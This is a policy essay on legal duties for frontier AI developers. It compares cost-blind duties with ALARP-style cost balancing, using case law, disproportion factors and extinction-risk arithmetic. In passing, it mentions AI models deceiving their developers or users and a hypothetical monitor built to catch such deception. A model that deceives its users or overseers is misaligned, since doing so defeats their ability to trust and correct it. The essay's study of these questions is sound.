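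Medical device makers faced this problem after 2010, when the Commission insisted that the phrase did not allow them to consider cost. The industry group for device certifiers reported that the change made it unclear how far a manufacturer had to reduce a risk before selling a product.

Manufacturers kept selling products, so they must have stopped reducing risk at some point. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a duty that sets no stopping point simply hides the one companies use. Device makers fell back on the "state of the art", a phrase the two consider so vague that it is circular, and some consultants advised clients to keep cost analyses in a separate document. Technical standards bodies also gain influence, because companies look to their standards to learn how much risk reduction is enough. Industry insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience deciding how much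 risk the public should bear.

If the law allows developers to weigh costs, they have to give reasons for not reducing risk further. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would let a developer consider whether a safeguard is worth its cost, whether it makes the system less useful, and whether the risk is large enough to justify the effort. They think the public has a stake in the answers. Companies tend to pass the cost of safeguards on to customers, and an expensive safeguard can keep a useful product off the market. Some of the most valuable systems, such as those that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first, may also be among the riskiest.

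Weighing risks against benefits can also go against the developer. A system may remain too dangerous for the benefits it offers even after the developer has done everything feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would keep such a system off the market, whereas a duty that only required developers to do their best would allow its release.

To prevent developers from abusing this freedom, the two would give risk more weight than cost and settle doubts in favour of precaution. They suggest ALARP partly because risk managers already understand it. Under some versions, the disproportion factor rises with the risk, which they consider well suited to AI, where much of the danger comes from unlikely but very grave outcomes.

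Settling doubts in favour of precaution would help with self-serving estimates, such as the safety team's cut from $400 million to $80 million in the earlier example. If both figures are credible, a regulator following this rule would use $400 million, and the developer would have to adopt the $1 billion safeguard. But credible estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ enormously. Someone has to decide which ones to take seriously, because if the regulator always used the highest, almost any safeguard would become mandatory and the duty would be nearly cost-blind.

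Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that this is a weak point, since commercial providers gain by settling doubts in favour of lower cost. They call the case against leaving such value judgements to technologists a strong objection, but think the law can overcome it. They propose taking part of the judgement away from companies by having a regulator with political legitimacy write guidance on acceptable risk, with contributions from the people AI systems affect. The EU has since created an AI Office, but the Code of Practice for frontier models still leaves providers to choose their own levels of acceptable risk. Unless that changes, the main remaining protection is that developers have to write down their reasoning, so outsiders can find mistakes in it.

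### Severity that looks infinite

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP directly to frontier AI. All three work on safety cases at the University of York. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety engineers normally assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that this method is hard to apply if releasing a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity "would appear to be infinite".

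They believe ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases the difficulty. Under it, the person or company responsible for the risk may release the system despite the remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

The earlier formula shows why this is doubtful. Let *q* be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe, and let *S* be the money value of the harm. The value of the risk removed, *B*, is then *q* × *S*, and the developer may refuse the safeguard only if

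*C* > *D* × *q* × *S*.

If the severity *S* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any *q* above zero, and no finite cost can exceed it. The disproportion factor *D* doesn't help, because it makes refusing a safeguard harder. ALARP then has the same result as a cost-blind duty, and the developer must adopt every safeguard that lowers the risk at all.

A developer that rejects a safeguard because its cost is grossly disproportionate has already treated the severity of a catastrophe as finite. That may be sensible, since people accept small risks to their own lives for modest benefits, and a finite number of people are alive. But ALARP does not set that finite value, so the word "grossly" can hide a judgement about how much human survival is worth. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly object that "as far as possible" hides the point at which a company stops reducing risk.

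Feakins and colleagues could reply that ALARP does not depend on a calculation. The court in *Edwards* asked whether the risk was insignificant in relation to the sacrifice, and people can often answer that question without putting a price on anything. Hardly anyone would want a developer to spend $100 billion to lower the chance of extinction from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. The $1 billion safeguard that removes a one-in-a-million chance is much harder to judge this way. Two reasonable regulators could disagree, and they would probably need figures to explain why.

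The paper is mainly about how to build safety cases and devotes only a few sentences to this point. Elsewhere it credits ALARP with requiring the duty holder to document what it did about each risk, then either accept the remaining risk or devote more resources to reducing it. This makes a particular person or company answerable for the decision to stop reducing a risk, although ALARP gives them no method for valuing extinction.

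### Safeguards that compete for the same people

A developer has limited safety specialists and computing power, and whatever it uses on a weak safeguard is unavailable for a better one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that weighing costs lets a developer ask whether a risk justifies spending "finite risk management resources". If the law demands every safeguard regardless of cost, the developer may spread its specialists too thinly or start with the measures an inspector is most likely to check.

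The argument is fairly weak when the scarce resource is money, since a cost-blind duty requires the developer to find more. It is stronger when the scarce resource is skilled staff, because someone who understands both dangerous pathogens and language models takes years to train, and a higher salary may only attract that person from another developer's safety team.

Suppose a developer has 100 such specialists for the year before a release. One large safeguard would occupy all of them and lower the chance of catastrophe by five in a million. Four smaller safeguards would each occupy 25 specialists and lower the chance by two in a million. The developer cannot finish all five in time.

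A cost-blind duty could deal with this by ranking safeguards, but the obvious ranking gives a poor result. If the developer starts with the safeguard that removes the most risk, it chooses the large one, uses up its staff and lowers the chance of catastrophe by five in a million. The four smaller ones would have lowered it by eight in a million. The duty should therefore require the developer to choose the combination that removes the most risk in total. If safeguard *i* removes risk *qᵢ* and needs *hᵢ* specialists, and the developer has *H* specialists altogether, it must choose the set that gives the largest

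Σ *qᵢ*, subject to Σ *hᵢ* ≤ *H*.

This assumes that the reductions add up, which they would not if two safeguards stopped the same attack. But the rule does not involve money, and nobody has to put a price on a life to apply it. A cost-blind duty can therefore set priorities without allowing expense as an excuse. ALARP would need a similar rule, because testing one safeguard at a time can also commit specialists to a weak measure when they could do more good elsewhere.

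To rank safeguards, a developer must estimate how much each one reduces risk, not just whether it does. This brings back some of the uncertainty and room for manipulation that defenders of the cost-blind duty want to avoid.

The developer also influences *H*. If it could retrain 100 of the engineers who make its models more capable, it would have 200 specialists instead of 100. A cost-blind duty would require this because it disregards the lost product work. The developer could also wait a second year and add the large safeguard to the four smaller ones, but by then its staff would probably have thought of a sixth safeguard. Ranking the safeguards tells the developer which to add first, but not when it may release the model. Under ALARP, it could ask whether another year's delay is grossly disproportionate to removing a five-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The lack of a stopping point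 is therefore a better reason to prefer ALARP than the shortage of specialists, which is a reason to draft a cost-blind duty more carefully.

### The European Commission's case against Britain

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the European Commission challenged the British "reasonably practicable" clause before the European Court of Justice and lost. Supporters of weighing costs can cite the result, but it helps them less than it first appears to.

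The dispute concerned a 1989 EU directive that requires employers to keep workers safe and healthy in everything connected with their jobs. According to its preamble, purely economic considerations should not override that aim. Member states may limit an employer's responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided with all due care. But Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission complained about that qualification in 1997 and took Britain to court in 2005.

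The Commission mainly argued that an employer was liable for any harmful event at work, even without being at fault, unless the exception in the directive applied. It also objected that the British clause let employers consider cost. But it conceded that the directive did not require a workplace with zero risk, and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precaution.

Britain replied that its gross disproportion test was narrow and objective, and that its courts did not consider the employer's own financial position. On that reading, an AI developer close to bankruptcy could not cite its lack of money to justify omitting a safeguard that a rich competitor would have to adopt.

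The European Court of Justice dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive imposed a general duty of safety but did not require member states to hold employers liable when they were not at fault. The more relevant question for AI is how far the duty itself extended. On that, the court found only that the Commission had not shown how the British clause fell short, because it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required of employers, apart from liability after an accident. The court did not decide whether the directive allowed employers to weigh cost against safety.

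British officials nevertheless welcomed the judgment as an endorsement. The Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a press release from the same day, said the court had "upheld" a key element of British law. But the clause survived because the European Commission had failed to prove its case against it.

Five months earlier, the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had answered the open question against Britain. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes his view that the proper test was whether an employer could technically eliminate or reduce the risk. Mengozzi accepted that balancing would rarely favour the employer, but he still thought the directive ruled balancing out, because EU law appeared to put the individual worker before "financial enterprise". He nevertheless advised the court to dismiss the case because he rejected the Commission's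 argument for strict liability. His opinion did not bind the court. McDonald, a barrister, thought the Commission could normally expect to win if it came back with Mengozzi's argument.

In *The Oracle has spoken*, Stewart (2007) thought the judgment had settled, for the time being, what defences employers had to criminal charges under the 1974 Act, but had left open how courts should read later British regulations implementing EU directives. He also described how Ireland had avoided the conflict by keeping the words "reasonably practicable" but redefining them to match the directive's exception for unforeseeable and exceptional events, apparently to the Commission's satisfaction.

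The Commission's difficulty was similar to the one Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe. It admitted that employers could leave some risk in place but did not clearly say how much. Mengozzi suggested technical feasibility as the limit, which showed that a cost-blind duty could still have definite content. A future court interpreting the AI Act's unqualified duty to "mitigate" systemic risks would find arguments in the case for both cost-blind and cost-balanced readings, but no ruling on cost.

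Laurent Vogel, a researcher at a European trade union institute, objected to the British clause on moral grounds. He wrote in the HESA Newsletter (2007) that a manager can sensibly tolerate a machine that makes the occasional faulty part if repairing the machine would cost far more than the waste. He argued that applying the same reasoning to workers means putting a price on human life and deciding that above a certain cost it is not worth protecting.

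Vogel's longer article in the HESA Newsletter, *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, discusses *Latimer v AEC Ltd* (1953), in which a film of oil had made a factory floor slippery. By Vogel's account, the employer did not have to keep workers out, because the loss from closing the factory outweighed the risk of a simple fracture, but the ruling would have been different if the danger had been fire. A supporter of ALARP could cite the same case, since the balance shifted towards safety as the potential harm grew more severe, and would presumably shift much further for extinction. But Vogel's objection would still apply wherever a developer left people in danger to save money, however large the sum.

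The two sides also disagreed about whether the British system worked. Britain told the court that it had long recorded some of the lowest accident numbers in the EU. Vogel replied that the official figures missed many accidents. A 2006 report from Britain's own regulator estimated that about 1,300 workers per 100,000 had an accident that kept them off work for at least three days, while employers had reported only 412 per 100,000. These figures don't isolate the effect of the clause, because accident rates also depend on inspections, compensation and the kinds of work people do. Vogel also thought it misleading to treat the clause as a key cause of Britain's results, good or bad.

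### A test that grew up around smaller accidents

ALARP developed around accidents that were frequent, measurable and limited in size. The owner in *Edwards* could learn from other roof falls, find out the price of timber supports, and assume that a fall would kill at most the people underneath. No such record exists for extinction, and the harm could reach everyone alive.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) extends ALARP to complex models, including deep neural networks, in safety-critical work. It starts from the premise that too much pessimism can block useful technology, while too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely. Its method counts a model's benefits as well as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, so that the duty holder can compare approaches. That comparison is much easier for a model that has a defined job and could replace an established engineering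 method than for a frontier model, which people use for thousands of tasks the developer never listed.

The rarity of an accident does not by itself rule out using ALARP. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, as Feakins and colleagues point out, although serious reactor accidents are rare. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident they have never seen partly from how often pumps and valves fail. But nobody has comparable figures for how often a highly capable model would deceive its developer. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because so much about it is uncertain.

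AI developers have so far mostly avoided the question of how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies in established industries usually set the acceptable level through explicit methods such as ALARP. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Many also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A developer can follow a threshold by adding a filter once a model can help with a certain step in making a weapon, without establishing how much danger remains.

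*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully companies explain themselves by scoring twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Many of the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say how likely such a harm could be before it became unacceptable. xAI gave a figure for harm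 from misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for the risk from misaligned models and described its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. No company documented a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking the views of outsiders or the public.

A numerical risk tolerance is easy to set, but proving that a real model meets it would be far harder. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an illustrative tolerance in its sketch of a safety case, under which a system is unacceptable if it has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

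Supporters of ALARP can cite these results in its favour. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and no law made the companies justify their choices as ALARP would require. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, not behaviour, so some companies may have done more analysis than they published. A legal duty could force them to disclose that analysis.

Opponents can answer that the companies may have little to disclose. ALARP requires an estimate of the risk before and after each safeguard, and none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on risk governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow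 governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development. If so, a law requiring better estimates would not be enough to produce them.

The outcome would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. *Edwards* puts it on the duty holder, so a developer that could not credibly estimate the risk would have to adopt the safeguard. If regulators enforced an ALARP duty this way, it would be nearly as demanding as a cost-blind duty until the estimates improved.

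## What balancing yields when extinction is possible

Under ALARP, how much a developer must spend to prevent a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people it could kill. If it could kill everyone, even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies a very large expense. ALARP and a cost-blind duty then disagree only about safeguards that do almost nothing to reduce the risk, and the practical difficulty is telling which those are.

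### The ALARP test as a formula

The earlier formula lets a developer refuse a safeguard only if its cost, *C*, exceeds *D* × *q* × *S*: the disproportion factor, the cut in the probability of catastrophe and the money value of the harm. If the harm consists of deaths, *S* is the number of deaths, *N*, multiplied by the value of preventing one death, *V*. The developer must therefore adopt the safeguard whenever

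*C* ≤ *D* × *V* × *N* × *q*.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that operators usually multiply the likelihood of an accident by a financial estimate of the harm. If the accident would affect people outside the site, they usually add the cost of cleaning up and of wider social and economic damage.

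Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate *V* from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death slightly, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. *V* is therefore not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use values of about that size.

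No court has said how large *D* should be. ONR traces the usual figures to John Locke, a former head of HSE, who proposed them at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for high risks to the public. HSE treats these as rules of thumb and has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion becomes "gross". It expects the factor to rise with the risk to each individual and with the severity of a major accident, so a regulator could argue for more than 10 when the accident is extinction.

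Both regulators also limit the use of the calculation. A nuclear operator cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk, or rely on it alone to argue that a further measure is unreasonable.

### The same safeguard against two disasters

Suppose preventing one death is worth $10 million and a safeguard costs $1 billion. The table shows how much the safeguard must lower the probability of a disaster before the developer has to adopt it.

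| Deaths in the disaster | Value of preventing it | Required reduction in probability, *D* = 1 | Required reduction in probability, *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1.25 in 100 million | 1.25 in 1 billion |

A cost-blind duty has no such threshold. For the smaller disaster, the two duties can therefore differ on any $1 billion safeguard that lowers the risk by less than 1 in 1,000, which may well include most safeguards a developer would consider. For extinction, they differ only when the reduction is below 1.25 in a billion, a range 800,000 times narrower.

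The $1 billion safeguard in the original example lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe is extinction, the reduction is worth $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive, so the developer must adopt the safeguard even under a plain balance. If the safeguard cost $100 billion, the developer could refuse it under a plain balance but not under ALARP with a factor of 10. Lowering the chance of extinction from two in a trillion to one in a trillion is worth only $80,000, so with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend at most $800,000 on it.

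Safeguards usually lower the chance of several disasters at once, and the developer has to add up the benefits. A filter on questions about pathogens might lower the chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $100 million. If it also lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, that would be worth another $80 million. A developer that ignored extinction because it seemed too remote could miss almost half the value of the filter.

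The inputs other than *q* are also open to dispute. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay, and people in poorer countries have less to spend. At $1 million a life, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher. A government that counted only the 330 million people in the United States would set the plain-balance threshold for extinction at about 3 in 10 million. Timing matters less. At HSE's effective discount rate of 1.5% a year for future health benefits, a catastrophe twenty years away would count for about three-quarters as much as one today. The choice between a factor of 1 and a factor of 10 moves the threshold only tenfold, whereas estimates of *q* can differ by a factor of many thousands.

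### Estimating one part in a billion

Engineers in other industries work with probabilities this small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aircraft engineers can estimate such probabilities from the failure rates of parts they have tested many times.

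Testing a whole system directly is useful only for much larger probabilities. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, researchers tested a model that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, it correctly identified 62 of 64 cracked welds but only 37 of 45 with porosity (small gas pockets in the metal). The researchers combined these results with the costs of inspection, repair and failure to compare the model with a human inspector. The 246 images were enough for errors that happen a few times in a hundred, but showing with 95% confidence that an error happens less than once in a billion trials would take about 3 billion trials without an error.

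Nobody can run repeated trials of extinction, so a developer has to estimate *q* by judging the chance that its model causes the catastrophe and the share of that chance that the safeguard removes. One expert might put the chance at 1 in 100 and think the safeguard removes one ten-thousandth of it, which makes *q* one in a million. A sceptic might put the chance at 1 in 100 million and think the safeguard removes one-hundredth of it, which makes *q* one in 10 billion. On the sceptic's estimate, even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would not have to spend more than $80 million. It could refuse a safeguard that cost more, although the sceptic rates the safeguard's proportional effect a hundred times higher than the expert does.

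A safeguard's effect also depends on what other safeguards are already in place. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a pandemic becomes an existential catastrophe only if two things go wrong, each with a probability of 10%, so the combined risk is 1%. A safeguard that halves either probability removes half a percentage point if it comes first, but only a quarter of a point if someone has already halved the other. Two developers could therefore honestly assign different values to the same safeguard. They would also have to judge whether a rival's model would have caused the same catastrophe anyway.

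In 2024 Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". They recommended that companies use limits on risk to inform their decisions but rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. They warned that a numerical limit on risk could reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described a lack of stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast.

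These difficulties make self-serving estimates much harder to catch. If the harm is extinction, the safety team's two figures in the earlier example, $400 million and $80 million, correspond to risk reductions of five in a billion and one in a billion. An auditor could not realistically show which was right.

Even under a cost-blind duty, the developer has to know that the safeguard lowers the risk. ONR expects operators to check whether a safety measure creates new risks, for instance by switching on when it should not. Software that monitors a model for signs of deception might likewise give more employees access to the model's weights, making theft slightly easier. When the expected benefit is one part in a billion, even a slight side effect could easily cancel it. So in the small range where the two duties disagree, engineers would often be unable to tell whether a safeguard helps.

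### When the expected loss has no limit

Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which covers extreme, unlikely outcomes. In a thin tail, probabilities shrink much faster than losses grow, so the worst outcomes add little to the expected loss. In a fat tail, probabilities shrink slowly. For example, if each successive loss is ten times as large and one-tenth as likely, each adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

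Weitzman showed that rare catastrophes with poorly known probabilities tend to have fat tails. An economist with little evidence about how widely outcomes vary has to allow that they may vary far more than the evidence suggests. Updating the estimate with new data does not remove the problem. If the expected loss from AI were infinite for this reason, ALARP would again become as strict as a cost-blind duty.

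Another climate economist, Nordhaus, replied that the infinite result requires unlimited exposure to loss as well as a fat tail. The journalist Ronald Bailey described one of Nordhaus's counterexamples in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?* The dismal theorem implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, and people plainly do not behave that way. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, preventing that risk is worth $800,000. To justify spending $10 trillion, each life would have to be worth $125 trillion. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus concluded that the right amount to spend depends on people's attitude to risk, the probability of the event and society's ability to use new knowledge to prevent it.

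Nordhaus's reply works well for extinction if only living people count and each life has a finite value, because the loss then cannot exceed $80 quadrillion, however fat the tail. But Weitzman's concern about thin evidence still applies to *q*. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million. The confidence-weighted average is about one in 10 million. A reduction of that size is worth about $8 billion, and almost all of that value comes from the estimate the developer considers unlikely.

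Uncertainty about *q* therefore usually strengthens the case for a safeguard. A developer that says it has no idea how much a safeguard helps has given a reason to adopt it, unless it can rule out the larger values. Similarly, when companies use cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure, HSE already expects them to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. Here it does, since the smaller estimate would justify spending at most $80 million with a factor of 10, and the larger one $800 billion.

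### How much governments should spend

Economists have mostly applied balancing to whole societies rather than to single safeguards. Shulman and Thornley examined what the American government should spend on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They listed precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and expected them to lower the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

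That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley valued each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discounted the total by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit was still $646 billion. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate and more typical values for lives and discounting, the benefits were more than 20 times the cost.

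The result depends on a judgement about how much the precautions would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what is known about ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and they may be right, since the spending would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget. Much more goes to pandemic precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, whose benefits do not depend on any view about AI.

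The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by noting that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per head. He then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline case gives no weight to future generations and sets the risk at 1% over ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

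On these assumptions, Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although in a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing. Those were mostly cases where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person about $88,000, given Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each person. The calculation appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with only one year of cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing. A higher risk would reverse that result. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose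 median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollars spent would be worth about twice what they cost.

Balancing can therefore reject some measures even when extinction is at stake. A $1 trillion programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1.25 in 100,000 to pass a plain balance that counts everyone alive. A $1 billion safeguard passes very easily because $1 billion is small compared with the world's resources, but measures that would take a large share of national income are much harder to justify.

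### Lives lost through delay

Safeguards can also lead to deaths if they delay AI that would have saved people. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an earlier paper that Jones summarises, examines what risk of killing everyone people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Extra income is worth less to people as they become richer, but extra years of life can directly offset the years a catastrophe might take away.

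Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this argument for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The simplest version of the model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if its launch succeeds. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

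(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The choice changes when people can wait for the technology to become safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait more than nine years when it is 50%. Discounting future years by 3% a year extends the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. In further versions of the model, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely, because researchers would learn most once they had the real system to study.

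A rough calculation shows how much these lives could matter to a safety duty. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, each day of delay would mean 170,000 more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 2-in-100,000 chance of extinction. A safeguard that delayed superintelligence by three months would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 2 in 1,000 to save more lives than were lost to the delay. At $10 million a life, each day of delay would cost $1.7 trillion, compared with the $1 billion it took to build the safeguard.

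Those assumptions strongly favour speed. No single model release is likely to end disease immediately, and delaying one product by three months may not delay medical progress by as much. Bostrom's model also gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. About 1 person in 130 actually dies each year, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A more realistic death rate would favour longer waits.

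There is also a moral objection to averaging over everyone, because a gamble can raise average life expectancy and still impose a high risk of early death on people who would have refused it. Older and sicker people have more to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom acknowledges, while younger and healthier people have more to lose. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the paper's perspective was not the view they would endorse all things considered, but might form part of a more plausible one.

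Companies might also accept too much risk if they made this decision themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also tries to calculate the best time to launch, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept even higher risks.

Under ALARP, a developer could not count most of the lives lost through delay as a reason to refuse a safeguard, because they fall outside its own undertaking. According to ONR, the regulator has slightly more freedom than the operator. When it decides how to act, it can consider risks that its decision would create elsewhere, but it believes it has no authority to weigh wider national goals such as "keeping the lights on". Faster medical progress looks more like one of those goals. A legislature that wanted safety duties to account for these lives would probably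 have to say so in the statute.

### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The calculations so far count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from living, and some philosophers consider that a much greater loss than the deaths. If the law also counted 8 trillion future lives, the plain-balance threshold for a $1 billion safeguard would fall about a thousandfold, to roughly 1.25 in 100 billion. The more future people the law counted, the closer a cost-balanced duty would come to a cost-blind one. Even in Jones's model, counting one future generation the size of today's population raises recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

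Shulman and Thornley think this argument implies policies too extreme for a democratic government. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, build permanently isolated underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living people are willing to pay on behalf of future generations. If each American would give $5 a year, that would support spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges.

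They also expect the practical difference to be small. The best precautions already pass a test that counts only living people, and each further precaution tends to remove less risk than the last. That seems reasonable while governments spend so little on the problem. It would be less reassuring to someone who thinks only very expensive measures, such as stopping frontier AI research for decades, could make much difference.

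Counting future people also weakens the case against delay, because the people who die during a ten-year wait are a much smaller share of the total when the survival of thousands of generations is at stake. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be the best choice on this view if they lower the risk of extinction. A developer who would have a duty to hurry if only living people counted could therefore have a duty to wait.

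Distrust of tiny probabilities, by contrast, is a reason to require fewer safeguards. Many people think it unreasonable to spend large sums to avert a one-in-a-billion chance, however terrible the outcome, partly because nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. A regulator could therefore ignore any reduction in risk below a cutoff of, say, one in a million. The two duties would then disagree over many more safeguards. A cost-balanced duty with a disproportion factor of 10 would normally require a developer to adopt a $1 billion safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 million, but the cutoff would allow the developer to refuse. The German Constitutional Court's exception for purely hypothetical dangers has a similar effect, although it depends on whether there are scientific grounds for concern rather than on a numerical cutoff.

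Applying a cutoff to each safeguard separately would produce bad results when many small measures add up. A thousand safeguards that each lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 million could together lower it by as much as 1 in 10,000. A developer that tested them one at a time could refuse them all, even though the total reduction would not be tiny. The regulator would therefore have to apply the cutoff to the developer's safety programme as a whole, and a developer facing a substantial risk of catastrophe would then seldom benefit from the cutoff.

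## Whether "state of the art" keeps raising the standard

A developer can always add one more safeguard, so a cost-blind duty needs a limit other than expense. Drafters usually set that limit with the phrase "state of the art". The developer must do whatever the best current knowledge makes possible, but need do no more, at least until someone invents a better safeguard.

If each new safeguard becomes compulsory as soon as someone shows that it works, the standard rises without legislators having to amend the law. This ratchet effect is attractive for a technology that changes every few months, but it depends on what "state of the art" means and who decides. Developers also have several reasons to hold the standard back.

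### How the standard rises

Suppose the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example is a monitor that detects when a model is deceiving its users, and nobody has built it yet. No developer has to adopt it, because even a cost-blind duty covers only what is possible. Then one developer builds the monitor, and outside testers confirm that it catches deception that other methods miss. Its rivals can no longer argue that the monitor is impossible, and under a cost-blind duty they cannot argue that $1 billion is too much. They must adopt the monitor or show that it would not make their own models safer.

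Once all developers have adopted the monitor, it is part of the minimum, and the next invention adds to that minimum. The minimum does not fall, because engineers still know how to build the monitor even if a developer would like to stop paying for it.

In symbols, let *pᵢ* be the level of protection that developer *i* has shown to be possible against some hazard. With *n* developers, the ratchet sets the legal minimum at

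max(*p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*).

A single developer can raise this figure, and none can lower it.

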